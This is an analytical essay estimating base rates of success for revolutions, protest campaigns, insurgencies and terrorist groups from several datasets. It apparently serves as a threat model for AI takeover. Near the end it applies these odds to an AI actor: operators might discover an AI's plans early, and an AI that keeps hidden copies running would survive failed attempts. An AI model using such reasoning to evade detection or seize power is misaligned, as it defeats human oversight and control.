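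Missing cases are a bigger problem for estimating a base rate. A failed insurgency leaves thousands of dead, but a protest movement that fails early may never reach the international press, so datasets are more likely to miss it. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reviews the evidence for this bias. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq searched for South American campaigns that NAVCO had missed and found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those eleven had succeeded. Chenoweth agreed that the first version of NAVCO had omitted some cases, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for inclusion. In their book, Chenoweth and Stephan had also tested an extreme scenario in which they counted half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still didn't have a higher success rate.

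Unrecorded failures could account for the whole gap only if NAVCO missed almost half of all nonviolent campaigns. Bringing the nonviolent success rate down from 51% to the violent rate of 26% would take about 96 unrecorded failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns on record, assuming no violent campaigns went unrecorded. A smaller undercount is much more plausible, so the true gap is probably narrower than the published one.

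The statistical evidence that nonviolence causes success is much weaker than the raw rates suggest. Dworschak reran the book's eight main regressions, which try to separate the effect of nonviolence from other differences between campaigns. In three of them, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect by itself. The book had printed significance stars beside those three estimates but explained in a footnote that the stars applied to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

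Dworschak then took the most detailed model that still gave a significant result, which used only the 134 campaigns with complete data, and added simulated nonviolent failures to it. One extra failure was usually enough to make the effect insignificant even at the lenient 10% level, which is unsurprising because the original result had only just passed that test. The original estimate implies that nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just below 1 to just above 7, so it includes both no advantage and a very large one.

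The model also controls for the number of participants, although Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolence works largely by attracting more of them. When Dworschak removed that control, the estimated effect grew and became less sensitive to failed campaigns missing from the data. It was still sensitive to unmeasured differences between campaigns, such as the popularity of the cause.

Crabtree and Holbein are harsher in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026). They say the book misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that modest changes to the models undo its findings. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for calling nonviolence substantially more effective, though they don't claim it backfires. In April 2026, the month Crabtree and Holbein's paper is dated, Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables. Their page for the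 book still describes nonviolent campaigns as more than twice as effective as violent ones.

That description is a fair summary of the raw rates, but it is unproven as a causal claim. Readers can set aside most of the dispute over regressions if they only need a base rate for mass campaigns, but not if they want to know whether a particular actor would improve its odds by renouncing violence.

### Beissinger's revolutions

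The other major dataset comes from Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton. In Laczó's interview *Mark R. Beissinger*, he defines a revolution as "a mass siege of an established government by its own population" that aims at regime change and substantive political or social change. The dataset has 345 such episodes, armed and unarmed. Beissinger leaves out protests that call for a leader to go but don't try to force the leader out. As Ustyuzhanin and colleagues recount, he excludes the Russian election protests of 2011–12, which drew up to 100,000 people in Moscow, because the protesters gathered in a square they had agreed on with the authorities and then went home.

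Clarke (2023), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, used Beissinger's list to identify 123 revolutions that had succeeded since 1900. Dividing 123 by the list's 345 entries gives an approximate overall success rate of 36%. This is between NAVCO's rates for violent and nonviolent campaigns, as one would expect from a list that includes both.

The success rate varies greatly by type of campaign. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most urban revolutionaries took up arms in the capital, and they succeeded less often as armies acquired more firepower. From the 1920s, many revolutionaries moved to the countryside, where they were safer but could do less to disrupt the government. Late in the twentieth century, they returned to the cities and relied on large numbers of people instead of weapons. Three-quarters of urban episodes were armed before 1985, and three-quarters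 have been unarmed since then.

Beissinger calls the typical modern form an "urban civic revolution", which brings as many people as possible into central squares and streets to force out a corrupt or repressive government. These revolutions make up about two-fifths of all episodes since 1985, and Beissinger says they succeed far more often than other types. They are also quick. The uprising against Marcos in the Philippines lasted four days and Ukraine's Orange Revolution about 17.

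Beissinger's claim that revolutions have become more successful and Chenoweth's finding of a decline mostly describe different periods. Beissinger compares recent decades with most of the twentieth century, while Chenoweth compares the 2010s with the peak of the 1990s. In the interview, Beissinger also reports a recent drop in the success rate. He attributes it to Russian and Chinese support for autocratic allies, and to governments having learned to keep crowds away from official buildings and repress them harder.

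The overall success rate also depends on the mix of violent and nonviolent campaigns. At NAVCO's long-run rates, a period with one nonviolent campaign for every three violent ones would have an overall success rate of 32%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 45%, even if neither method became more effective. At the rates since 2010, that mostly nonviolent mix would have a success rate of at most 28%. A shift to unarmed methods can therefore raise the overall rate over a century, but a fall in the success of each method can erase that gain within a decade.

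### How often the old regime returns

Clarke examined how many of the 123 successful revolutions the old regime reversed. To count as a counterrevolution, an attempt had to start within ten years, use irregular means such as a coup, invasion or rebellion, and involve people who had held office under the old regime. A former ruling party's return through an election didn't count.

Old regimes made 98 attempts at counterrevolution against 65 of the revolutions, and 22 of the attempts succeeded. So 53% of the new governments faced at least one attempt, and 18% fell to one. Of the 22 successful counterrevolutions, 17 began in the year of the revolution's victory or in the next three calendar years.

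Of the 22 revolutions whose governments fell, 18 had killed fewer than 1,000 people, and half had killed fewer than 50. Clarke estimates that once a counterrevolution starts, its chance of success is about 50% after a nonviolent revolution and 10% after a very violent one. Violence during the revolution made no significant difference to whether the old regime tried to return.

Clarke argues that a nonviolent revolution wins by persuading the old regime's soldiers to stand aside, which leaves their army intact. If the generals later turn against the new government, it has no force of its own and often depends on a quarrelsome coalition. Rebels who win a war already have an army. In Cuba, a largely nonviolent uprising in 1933 produced a government that fell after 100 days to a coup led by Fulgencio Batista. Castro's government, which came to power with its own army in 1959, defeated at least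 three attempts to remove it, including the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs.

Violent winners may also have been stronger to start with, because only a strong movement can defeat a national army. Clarke controls for features of the country and the old regime, such as income, population and how long the ruler had held office, but a movement's strength is harder to measure. Fighting a war may therefore explain less of the difference than Clarke's estimates suggest.

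These figures allow a rough estimate of how many campaigns succeed and avoid a restoration. If 53% of both kinds of revolution face a challenge, the old regime would reverse about 26% of nonviolent revolutions and 5% of very violent ones. Applying those shares to NAVCO's success rates leaves 37% of nonviolent campaigns and 25% of violent ones with a lasting victory, which cuts the gap between them roughly in half. The exact percentages are unreliable because the calculation combines two datasets and treats every violent campaign as very violent.

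Even these figures overstate how long the winners last, because a new government can collapse without the old one returning. Beissinger finds that governments brought to power by urban civic revolutions are less stable and shorter-lived than those brought to power by other revolutions. They also inherit the old state and its corrupt networks. Political freedom increases but tends to erode again, and corruption barely changes.

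### Uprisings since 2022

Several recent uprisings removed a leader within weeks, yet they would be hard to code consistently.

| Uprising | Leader removed | Who governed next | The protesters' choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, 2022 | President Gotabaya Rajapaksa | His prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe | No |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina | Muhammad Yunus, an economist whom student leaders had proposed | Yes |
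| Nepal, 2025 | Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli | Sushila Karki, a former chief justice whom many protesters backed | Yes |
| Madagascar, 2025 | President Andry Rajoelina | Colonel Michael Randrianirina, whose army unit had joined the protests | No |

All four campaigns succeeded if success means removing the leader, but only two did if it also means that the protesters' choice took over. Neither figure is a base rate, because the table only includes uprisings that brought down a leader. Large protests in Kenya and Georgia during the same years did not remove the governments.

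Madagascar is the clearest case of a protest that ended in an army takeover. Demonstrations over water and power cuts began in September 2025. In October an elite unit refused to act against the protesters and sided with them, and its colonel became president. This would presumably count as a successful coup in a coup dataset, but it could also count as a successful uprising in a dataset of mass campaigns.

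Ustyuzhanin and colleagues call such events "coupvolutions", in which a coup ends a mass uprising and meets many of the protesters' demands. They put Ecuador's two-day uprising of January 2000 in this category and also code it as a complete success. Leaving out coupvolutions would show how often crowds win without soldiers taking over, but it would also exclude some of the cases in which crowds did the most to split an army.

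Rajoelina first came to power in Madagascar in 2009 after street protests and an army mutiny, and he lost power in much the same way in 2025. Clarke classes the 2009 episode as a counterrevolution because it overturned the government that a largely peaceful uprising had installed in 2002.

The campaigns in Bangladesh and Nepal are hard to classify as violent or nonviolent. Most of the protesters were unarmed, and the security forces did much of the killing. But crowds in Bangladesh attacked police stations and killed officers, and crowds in Nepal set fire to the parliament building. Both campaigns fit the unarmed category in Ustyuzhanin and colleagues' dataset, but it is much less clear whether they relied "overwhelmingly" on nonviolent methods, as NAVCO requires of nonviolent campaigns.

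Bulgaria's government resigned in December 2025 after weeks of mass protests over the budget and corruption. If the protesters aimed to remove the national leadership, the campaign was maximalist and it succeeded. But a parliamentary democracy's cabinet can resign without any change of regime, so Beissinger probably would not call this a revolution. Adding such cases would raise the success rate, since an elected prime minister gives up far less by resigning than a dictator does.

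Whether Sri Lanka's 2022 protest campaign counts as a success depends on how long after the protests the coder measures the outcome. Rajapaksa fled within days of the crowd storming his residence in July 2022, which meets NAVCO's one-year rule. Parliament then replaced him with Wickremesinghe, largely with votes from Rajapaksa's own party, and the new president sent troops to clear the protest camp. The change that many of the protesters had wanted came in September 2024, two years after the campaign's peak, when voters in an ordinary election chose Anura Kumara Dissanayake, whose party had spent decades outside the political establishment.

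## Correcting for failed attempts that the datasets leave out

Most armed groups collapse before they kill enough people to enter a civil-war dataset. Two of the published rates of rebel victory in civil wars are 10% and 24%. Counting the groups that collapse earlier lowers the estimated chance that a new group will win to roughly 2% to 6%. The size of the correction is uncertain, but researchers who look for small and short-lived groups keep finding many that the standard datasets miss.

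Suppose that 100 groups take up arms, 25 of them grow enough to pass a dataset's threshold, and 6 of those 25 win. The success rate in the dataset is 24%. If no group wins without passing the threshold, the true rate is only 6%, which is the dataset's rate multiplied by the share of groups that pass. A minimum number of participants distorts the success rate for protest campaigns in the same way that a minimum number of deaths distorts it for wars.

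A death threshold can also exclude bloodless victories, which would make the published success rate too low. This is a concern for coups and mass protests, but much less so for guerrillas, who rarely take a capital without 25 people dying.

### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

In *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), the political scientist Janet Lewis identified 16 rebel groups that had formed in Uganda since 1986, when the current president, Yoweri Museveni, seized power. New rebel groups are hard to study because they are small and secretive, and often have no name yet. Uganda was an unusually good place to study them because its amnesty law lets former rebels talk openly. *Initiating Insurgency*, a poster from Lewis's doctoral research, reports more than 230 interviews with former rebel leaders, officials, conflict experts and civilians who had lived where the groups formed. She also collected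 Ugandan newspaper articles on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002.

Lewis calls a group viable if it kept a base with at least 100 troops in the target country for three months. Only four of the 16 managed this: the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. The other 12 couldn't hold a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the government destroyed them or forced them across a border.

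UCDP's conflict data include seven of the 16 groups, and the Correlates of War dataset includes only the LRA. At least three of UCDP's seven therefore never became viable, so its threshold of 25 deaths admits some early failures. It still excludes more than half of the groups. Lewis also compiled a list of 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. According to Gjerløw's review of her book, only 32% of them, or about 27, appear in the UCDP data.

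These omissions affect most of the research on how civil wars start. Lewis checked ten leading political science journals from 2003 to 2019 and found 189 quantitative articles on the subject. Of these, 147 (78%) used one of four standard datasets, none of which is designed to record the earliest stage of a rebellion.

Lewis attributes the early failures to the government finding out about the groups. Even a weak state can destroy a new rebel group once it knows where the group is, and nearby civilians usually know. Lewis argues that civilians keep quiet when people they trust, mostly relatives, tell them that the rebels are capable and their cause is just. She expects such talk to spread further where most people belong to one ethnic group. Merriman (2020), in *Kinship and insurgency*, reports that news travelled eight times as widely in an ethnically homogeneous Ugandan village as in a mixed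 one, and that all four viable groups operated in homogeneous areas.

With only four viable groups, it is hard to rule out other explanations. Merriman objects that Lewis pays too little attention to ideology. One of the groups she compares wanted to restore a deposed president, Milton Obote, which surely affected how local people saw it. But the failure rate doesn't depend on who is right about the cause. Three-quarters of the groups failed almost immediately, even though, as *How Insurgency Begins* recounts, the government was very weak when the period began.

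Museveni's government later built a network of civilian informants, with a security representative in every village. By the time Lewis gave her talk in 2020, no rebel groups were operating in Uganda, and she thought this network was largely the reason. People who expect the authorities to catch them quickly mostly don't try to rebel. Attempts are therefore more common where the state is poorly informed, and even a complete list of them would overstate a rebellion's chances against a government that watches its population closely.

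### What no successes in 16 can tell us

None of the 16 groups took power. Museveni has been president since 1986 and claimed his sixth election victory in January 2021 (Epstein 2021, *The Truth About Museveni's Crimes*). The LRA, the last rebel group to operate extensively inside Uganda, has not attacked there since 2005.

All 16 groups could have failed even if each had some chance of success. If each had the same chance *p* of winning, all 16 would fail with probability (1 − *p*)^16. That probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 17%, so 17% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. At the civil-war rate of 24%, all 16 would fail only about 1% of the time, so that rate is a poor fit for groups that are just starting. Sixteen Ugandan groups are too few to narrow the range much further, because all 16 would fail 19% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 67% of the time if it were 2.5%.

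This calculation wrongly treats the groups as independent. They all faced the same president, and some fighters from the Holy Spirit Movement joined the LRA after the movement's defeat. Their 16 failures are therefore weaker evidence than 16 independent failures would be, so the real upper bound is somewhat above 17%.

The success rate also depends heavily on the starting year. Museveni's own rebels won a five-year war in January 1986, just before Lewis's sample begins. Adding them would make the record 1 success in 17, or 6%, but would leave out the groups that failed in the same period, such as the Uganda Freedom Movement, which fought the same government in the early 1980s. A fair count would start years earlier and include every group that formed, which would probably put the rate below 6%.

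### Counts of armed groups worldwide

Two larger counts by the political scientist Iris Malone come closer to a global rate than data from one country can. In *Insurgency Formation and Civil War Onset* (2018), Malone identified 963 armed groups that began violent campaigns between 1970 and 2012. Only 25% of their campaigns became full insurgencies.

Malone later compiled the Armed Groups Dataset, which covers 1,343 groups over the same years. In *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, Rubin and Malone (2024) use the dataset to ask whether support from foreign states helps groups escalate to civil war. They analyse 1,274 conflicts, each between one armed group and one government. Of these, 260 (20%) reached 25 battle deaths in a year, and 78 (6%) reached 1,000.

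The share may have fallen from 25% to 20% because the longer list added mostly small groups, though the two counts may also define an insurgency differently. An even longer list would probably lower the share again, because a group has to leave some trace to be counted.

Other features of the data make 20% too low an estimate of how often attempts to seize power escalate. The dataset includes environmental and anarchist groups, such as the Earth Liberation Front, that weren't trying to take over a state. If a third of the conflicts involved such groups, and none of those escalated, then 31% of the rest would have escalated. Some groups also escalate slowly. According to *Appendix: FORGE Mapping*, a list of rebel groups and their founding dates, the Free Aceh Movement formed in Indonesia in 1976 but did not reach the threshold for battle deaths until 1989. A group founded in 2010 had little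 time to escalate before the Armed Groups Dataset ends in 2012.

The share of groups that UCDP includes also varies by place. It is 20% worldwide, but 32% for Lewis's groups in central and eastern Africa and 44% for those in Uganda. Lewis searched more intensively than a global project could, so she presumably missed fewer failures, which should make her shares lower. They are probably higher because her region had weak states and many wars, whereas the global list includes small groups in rich countries with effective police. An estimate of the odds against a strong state should therefore start from a share below 20%.

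### How often terrorist groups win

Studies of terrorism provide a separate check because they include groups that never fought a war. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, a RAND study, examined 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. By the end of that period, 244 were still active. Another 136 had splintered, meaning that their members carried on under other names. The remaining 268 had ended along with most of their members' terrorism:

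- 114 (43%) turned to nonviolent politics.
- Police and intelligence agencies broke up 107 (40%).
- 27 (10%) achieved their goals.
- Military force defeated 20 (7%).

The 10% victory rate uses the smallest of several possible denominators:

| Groups counted | Calculation | Victory rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ended, excluding splintered groups | 27 of 268 | 10% |
| Ended, including splintered groups | 27 of 404 | 7% |
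| All groups, including active ones | 27 of 648 | 4% |

Jones and Libicki report that 25% of groups that became involved in an insurgency won, compared with 10% of all the groups that ended. Counting only groups that reached the insurgency stage therefore raises the victory rate even within a single dataset, to almost the same level as the 24% for rebels in centre-seeking civil wars. Counting only large groups has a similar effect. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over 25% of the time, but victory was rare for those with fewer than 1,000, and nearly two-thirds of groups had fewer than 100.

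Most of the 27 victories were not seizures of power. Jones and Libicki count a group as victorious if it got what it wanted, even if its violence had little to do with the result. Their example is Armenian groups that disbanded when the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent. The winners usually had narrow goals, such as changing a policy or a border. The count also includes South Africa's African National Congress, which took office by winning an election in 1994. If a third of the 27 had taken control of a state by force, the rate of seizing power would be 9 of 268, or about 3%.

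The list probably misses many early failures as well. The database behind it tracked only international attacks until 1998, so a group that attacked only at home and collapsed in the 1970s could easily be missing. *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips 2017) compared eight datasets and found that the smaller ones tend to show groups lasting longer. Phillips thinks the smaller datasets probably overlook small, short-lived groups. One of the larger datasets has more than 2,000 groups for almost the same years. If those extra groups were real and none of them won, the 27 victories would give a rate of about 1.3%.

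But a correction can also go too far. Larger datasets can count one group several times under different aliases, or include drug traffickers. Terrorism researchers have often repeated David Rapoport's 1992 estimate that perhaps 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year. Phillips found no dataset that supported it. The share of groups that lasted less than a year ranged from 25% to 74% across datasets and averaged about half. Early failure is common, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that nine out of ten groups disappear almost unnoticed.

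### Combining escalation and victory

The chance that a new group wins is the chance that it reaches a full insurgency multiplied by the chance that it wins from there. Using Malone's 25% for escalation and the 24% for centre-seeking wars gives 6%. The 10% victory rate for civil wars of all kinds gives 2.5%. Other combinations are possible:

| Groups that escalate | Victory rate after escalation | Overall |
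|---|---|---|
| 25% become full insurgencies | 24%, centre-seeking wars | 6% |
| 25% become full insurgencies | 10%, civil wars since 1945 | 2.5% |
| 32% enter UCDP data (central and eastern Africa) | 10%, UCDP | 3.2% |
| 20% reach 25 deaths in a year | 10%, UCDP | 2% |
| 6% reach 1,000 deaths in a year | 28%, Toft's larger wars | 1.7% |

The last two rows are the most consistent because each takes both figures from conflicts of roughly the same size. Their estimates are similar even though one uses a low threshold and the other a high one. A higher threshold excludes more groups, but those that remain win more often, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The 6% estimate is probably too high because it applies the success rate of substantial wars to every group that managed an insurgency.

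All of these figures are rough. They come from multiplying rates for different populations. Malone's groups were active between 1970 and 2012, while the 24% comes from wars between 1955 and 2007. The escalation rates are also mostly per group, whereas the victory rates are per war or per episode of fighting. If we used the earlier estimated victory rate of about 10% per group, which assumed two groups in every centre-seeking war, the 6% would fall to 2.5%.

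UCDP's way of counting creates an error in the other direction. If UCDP splits a rebel group's war into three episodes and the group wins the last, that counts as one win in three. The 10% rate therefore understates the chance that such a group eventually wins.

Another problem is that Malone counted armed groups in general, not just those that wanted the national government. If centre-seeking groups and separatists are equally likely to become insurgencies, the 25% applies to both. But if only 15% of centre-seeking groups became insurgencies, their overall success rate would be 3.6%, and if 35% did, it would be 8.4%. The published counts don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

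A reasonable estimate is that a newly formed armed group trying to take over a state has a 2% to 6% chance of success, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. This estimate still excludes plots that police break up before the first attack. No dataset records how many plots end this way, but if half did, the chance of success measured from the plotting stage would be 1% to 3%. The omission matters for AI because an AI's operators might discover its plans before it acted openly.

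### First attempts and repeated attempts

Some organisations fail and try again, which raises their chance of winning eventually. Castro's attack on the Moncada barracks failed in 1953, but he won the war of 1956–59. The Bolsheviks helped lead an armed uprising in Moscow in December 1905, which the army crushed, but they took power in October 1917. These two organisations succeeded in two of their four attempts, so their success rate is 50% per attempt but 100% per organisation.

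Even these famous cases are hard to count. In July 1917, the Bolsheviks joined armed demonstrations in Petrograd that the government put down, and historians disagree about whether this was an attempt to seize power. If it was, the Bolsheviks succeeded once in three attempts. Castro founded the 26th of July Movement in 1955 and named it after the date of the Moncada attack. A dataset that lists groups by name could record the movement as a new group that won its only war, and leave out the failed attack on Moncada.

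Whether a failed organisation gets another chance depends on what its opponent does next. Castro could make a second attempt because Batista's government released him in an amnesty in 1955, less than two years into a 15-year sentence. Suppose an organisation has the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, and a chance *s* of being able to try again after each failure. Its chance of eventually winning is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*s*).

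| Chance of another attempt after a failure | Eventual success at 2.5% per attempt | Eventual success at 6% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 39% |

If an actor has a 50% chance of surviving each failure, trying again roughly doubles its chance of eventually succeeding, and if it has a 90% chance of surviving, trying again multiplies that chance by more than six. How well an actor survives failure can therefore matter more than whether its chance per attempt is 2.5% or 6%. An AI actor that could not survive detection belongs in the first row, and one that could keep hidden copies running is closer to the third.

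In reality, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. The Bolsheviks had more experience in 1917 than in 1905, but they also faced a much weaker state. Museveni took part in a failed invasion of Uganda in 1972, well before his own rebels won. Once in office, he used what he knew about rebellion to make it much harder for anyone else to rebel.

Experience can also count for little in a new setting. Che Guevara helped Castro win in Cuba, then failed in Congo in 1965 and again in Bolivia, where soldiers killed him in 1967. Cases of revolutionaries who failed and later succeeded therefore can't show how much a first failure improves the odds of a second attempt.

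There appears to be no published success rate for first attempts. Counts of armed groups can't substitute for one, because a new group may include people who have rebelled before. In the RAND data, 136 of the 648 groups splintered, and their members joined or founded other groups. The Armed Groups Dataset records whether a group's founding members included former rebels and whether the group split from an earlier one. If researchers added how each campaign ended, they could compare newcomers with veterans. The 2% to 6% range mixes first and later attempts, so if practice helps, the rate for first attempts alone is lower.

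## Military strength, foreign support and state weakness as causes of success

Rebels win more often when they can match the army in open battle, when a foreign power starts helping them or stops helping the government, and when the state they fight is poor. These patterns are fairly clear, but it is much harder to show that any of these conditions causes victory, because foreign governments choose which groups to back and researchers usually rate a group's strength after they know how its war ended.

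The 2% to 6% chance of success for a new armed group is an average that includes both groups backed by a superpower and groups with a few dozen rifles. The size of these effects therefore matters when estimating a particular group's chance.

### Fearon and Laitin's model of a civil war

Fearon and Laitin divide a civil war into periods. In each period of fighting, the rebels win with probability *pR*, the government wins with probability *pG*, and otherwise the war continues. A win usually follows a shock, such as a foreign power joining one side or abandoning the other, but it can also come from luck in battle or a collapse of morale.

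Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year the rebels have a 4% chance of winning (*pR*) and the government has an 8% chance (*pG*). The war then has a 12% chance of ending each year, so its expected length is 1/0.12, or about eight years. Rebels win 4 of every 12 wars that end, so their chance of eventual victory is one in three.

| Rebels' yearly chance | Government's yearly chance | Rebels eventually win | Expected length |
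|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 33% | 8.3 years |
| 8% | 8% | 50% | 6.3 years |
| 4% | 4% | 50% | 12.5 years |
| 2% | 4% | 33% | 16.7 years |

Halving the government's yearly chance of winning improves the rebels' odds of eventual victory as much as doubling their own yearly chance, but the war lasts twice as long as it would if their chance had doubled. A group that is very hard to destroy can therefore have good odds of eventually winning even if it is unlikely to win in any given year.

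Fearon and Laitin define a weak state as one where *pR* is relatively large and *pG* relatively small. They use this to explain why weak states have more civil wars. A group prefers fighting to having no share of power if

*pR* × π − *pG* × *d* > *c*(1 − δ)

where π is the value of controlling the government for one period, *d* is the harm of having lost, *c* is the cost of a period of fighting, and δ is how much the group values the next period relative to this one. For a very patient group, the right-hand side is close to zero. At 4% and 8%, such a group would fight if power were worth more than twice what defeat would cost it.

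War is expensive, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each a share of power in line with its chances. Fearon and Laitin argue that such deals usually fail because neither side can believe three promises:

1. Neither side will seize the whole government once they share it.
2. A side that does seize it will not kill, imprison or persecute the loser.
3. A loser who is spared will not go back to war.

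A deal would be possible if either side could make even one of these promises credible. For example, if losers could reliably promise peace, winners would have no reason to eliminate them. Without that promise, even a winner who feels no hatred would be prudent to eliminate a rival. Sharing power therefore exposes both sides to the risk of elimination immediately, while fighting postpones it.

In the model, the two sides attempt to share power only if 2*c* ≥ *pd* + *k*(1 − *p*δ), where *p* is the chance that a period ends in stalemate and *k* is the cost of eliminating the loser. Power-sharing deals are therefore least likely in slow, low-cost guerrilla wars where defeat means death. States at war with each other can make deals more easily because both keep their armies afterward. Among wars that began and ended after 1945, the median war between states lasted less than three months, compared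 with about seven years for civil wars.

### Changes in foreign support

Fearon and Laitin randomly chose 30 civil wars from their list and studied expert accounts of each to examine how the wars ended. Two of the wars contained separate rebellions with different aims, so the sample covered 32 conflicts. In 25 of these (78%), foreign states gave militarily significant support to the government, the rebels or both. The political scientist Patrick Regan had earlier found military or economic support in 64% of 140 conflicts, so the random sample may contain slightly more intervention than usual.

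Support for one side often brings in support for the other. In Angola, as Rubin and Malone recount, American and South African help for the UNITA rebels led the Soviet Union and Cuba to help the government. Fearon and Laitin therefore looked for changes in support. They found changes that helped to end 15 of the 23 finished conflicts (65%). Sorting their 15 cases by which side the change favoured gives a striking result:

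| Change in foreign support | Conflicts | How they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the rebels | 7 | 5 rebel victories, 2 power-sharing deals |
| Favoured the government | 7 | 7 government victories |
| Both sides lost support | 1 | Government victory |

The rebel victories include two cases of de facto autonomy, and some victorious governments made minor concessions. The change sometimes came years before the war ended. The Soviet Union cut its aid to Ethiopia in 1989, two years before Eritrean separatists won. Egypt withdrew its troops from North Yemen in 1967, and the war there wound down over the next three years.

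Fearon and Laitin examined each sponsor's motives to see whether foreign states were simply abandoning sides that were already losing, and concluded that most of the motives had little to do with the progress of the war. (Their draft gives two counts, 14 of 23 and 16 of 23.) Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, cut aid to Ethiopia because he was changing Soviet policy across Africa. In Rwanda, by contrast, the Tutsi-led rebels helped to overthrow the Hutu forces' protector, President Mobutu of neighbouring Zaire, and benefited from his fall.

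The 65% is probably too high. Jennifer Bernal, Fearon and Laitin's research assistant, coded every finished war on the list and found that changes in foreign support significantly influenced only 35% of the endings. She also disagreed with Fearon and Laitin about three of the 22 random cases they had coded too. Bernal attributed Castro's victory in 1959 partly to fading American support for Batista, but Fearon and Laitin did not think the change mattered. If experts can't agree about a war as well documented as Cuba's, the coding of obscure wars is probably even less reliable.

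Fearon and Laitin concede that they may also have missed changes in support that had no effect. Their table contains one possible example. The United States and Thailand stopped backing the hill-tribe rebels in Burma, but that war was still listed as unfinished in 2008.

In 2008, Fearon and Laitin judged that NATO was keeping Afghanistan's government in power but could not defeat the Taliban. They did not predict what would happen if NATO left. The Taliban captured Kabul in 2021 as the last American troops were leaving, which fits the model well. But the United States left partly because it had failed to win, so this isn't a clean test of the model.

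The apparent effect of foreign support could shrink when tested statistically, as happened with changes of leader. The case histories suggested that a new leader on one side helped to end nine of 22 wars. But when Fearon and Laitin ran a preliminary statistical test on changes of government leader, they found little sign of an effect after excluding leaders whom the rebels had overthrown. They had not yet run the equivalent test for foreign support.

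### Whether sponsors choose groups that would fight anyway

Rubin and Malone's data cover an earlier stage, escalation to civil war, measured here as at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Of the 328 conflicts where the group had a foreign state sponsor, 169 (52%) escalated, compared with 91 of the 946 (10%) where it had none.

Some of that gap must come from selection, since governments want to sponsor rebel groups that can fight. Rubin and Malone find that groups with combat veterans or a political wing were more likely to attract sponsors, and both features could also help a group escalate without a sponsor. Sponsors were also more common where neighbouring countries were poor or the target state was in a military dispute.

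To separate the two explanations, Rubin and Malone fitted three models to 1,082 conflicts and tested them on the remaining 192. They scored each model by its AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen group that reached civil war than to a randomly chosen group that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information in the model | AUC |
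|---|---|
| Sponsorship only | 0.72 |
| Features of the group and its region | 0.897 |
| Both | 0.921 |

Rubin and Malone conclude that once you know a group has experienced fighters and a political wing, learning that it has a sponsor barely improves the prediction.

Rubin and Malone's results seem more consistent with an effect of sponsorship than this conclusion implies. The model without sponsorship was already so accurate that adding any one variable could not have raised its AUC by much. In the data used for fitting, adding sponsorship cut the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits, from 782 to 692. By the usual test for such models, a drop that large from one added variable would almost never happen by chance, though Rubin and Malone describe the improvement as not significant.

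This doesn't establish that sponsors cause escalation either, because the dataset doesn't record when sponsorship began. A group counts as sponsored if it received support at any point, including after its war had begun. Rubin and Malone cite separate data in which 81 of 126 foreign-backed groups that fought civil wars (64%) first received support before reaching 25 deaths. The other 45 were already at war when support arrived, so it can't explain why they escalated. The true effect is therefore probably well below fivefold but above zero.

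### Rebel strength and the wealth of the state

Some researchers think military capability matters less in civil wars than in wars between states. *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)* (Aronson, Huth and colleagues, 2015) contrasts military capability with explanations based on the two sides' political and economic programmes. The best-known data on rebel strength nonetheless show a large effect.

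*It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan 2009) rated individual rebel groups instead of treating each war as a single contest. Its data cover 404 pairings of a government with a rebel group since 1945. The analysis of outcomes excluded coups and colonial wars, leaving 288 endings. Rebels won 46 of these (16%), governments won 62, formal agreements ended 69, and most of the other 111 petered out.

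They then used a regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of a particular ending relative to the fighting continuing. Converting their coefficients for rebel victory into multiples gives the following:

| Factor | Odds of rebel victory multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels stronger than the army (compared with weaker) | 10.8 | 2.7 to 43 |
| Rebels about equal to the army (compared with weaker) | 3.6 | 1.5 to 8.9 |
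| National income per person doubles | 0.62 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| Rebels firmly hold territory | 0.74 | 0.33 to 1.7 |

In the model, rebels stronger than the army have a nearly 50% chance of winning at the outset. The intervals are wide because only about 3% of the observations involve rebels who were stronger than the government, and another 7% involve rebels at parity.

The strength ratings may also be biased by hindsight. They describe how well rebels could fight a conventional war, which researchers judge largely from how well the rebels did fight. A researcher who knows that a group captured the capital would find it hard to rate that group as weak. If hindsight affected even a few of the ratings, the tenfold multiple would be much too high.

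Holding territory had no clear effect on whether rebels won, but it made wars last longer. Cunningham and his colleagues distinguish the power to hurt a government from the power to survive its attacks. The FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, had plenty of power to survive. It never captured a major city, but for decades the army couldn't drive it out of the countryside. In Fearon and Laitin's terms, the rebels' chance of winning (*pR*) and the government's (*pG*) were both low.

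The results also conflict with the model's assumption that those chances stay constant. Every kind of ending became less likely as a war went on, and the chance of government victory fell fastest. The coefficients imply that the ratio of government to rebel victories is about 28% lower after ten years of war than after one. But this pattern could appear even if the chances in each war were constant, because governments quickly defeat the weakest groups, and the rebels still fighting after ten years are therefore stronger on average than those who started.

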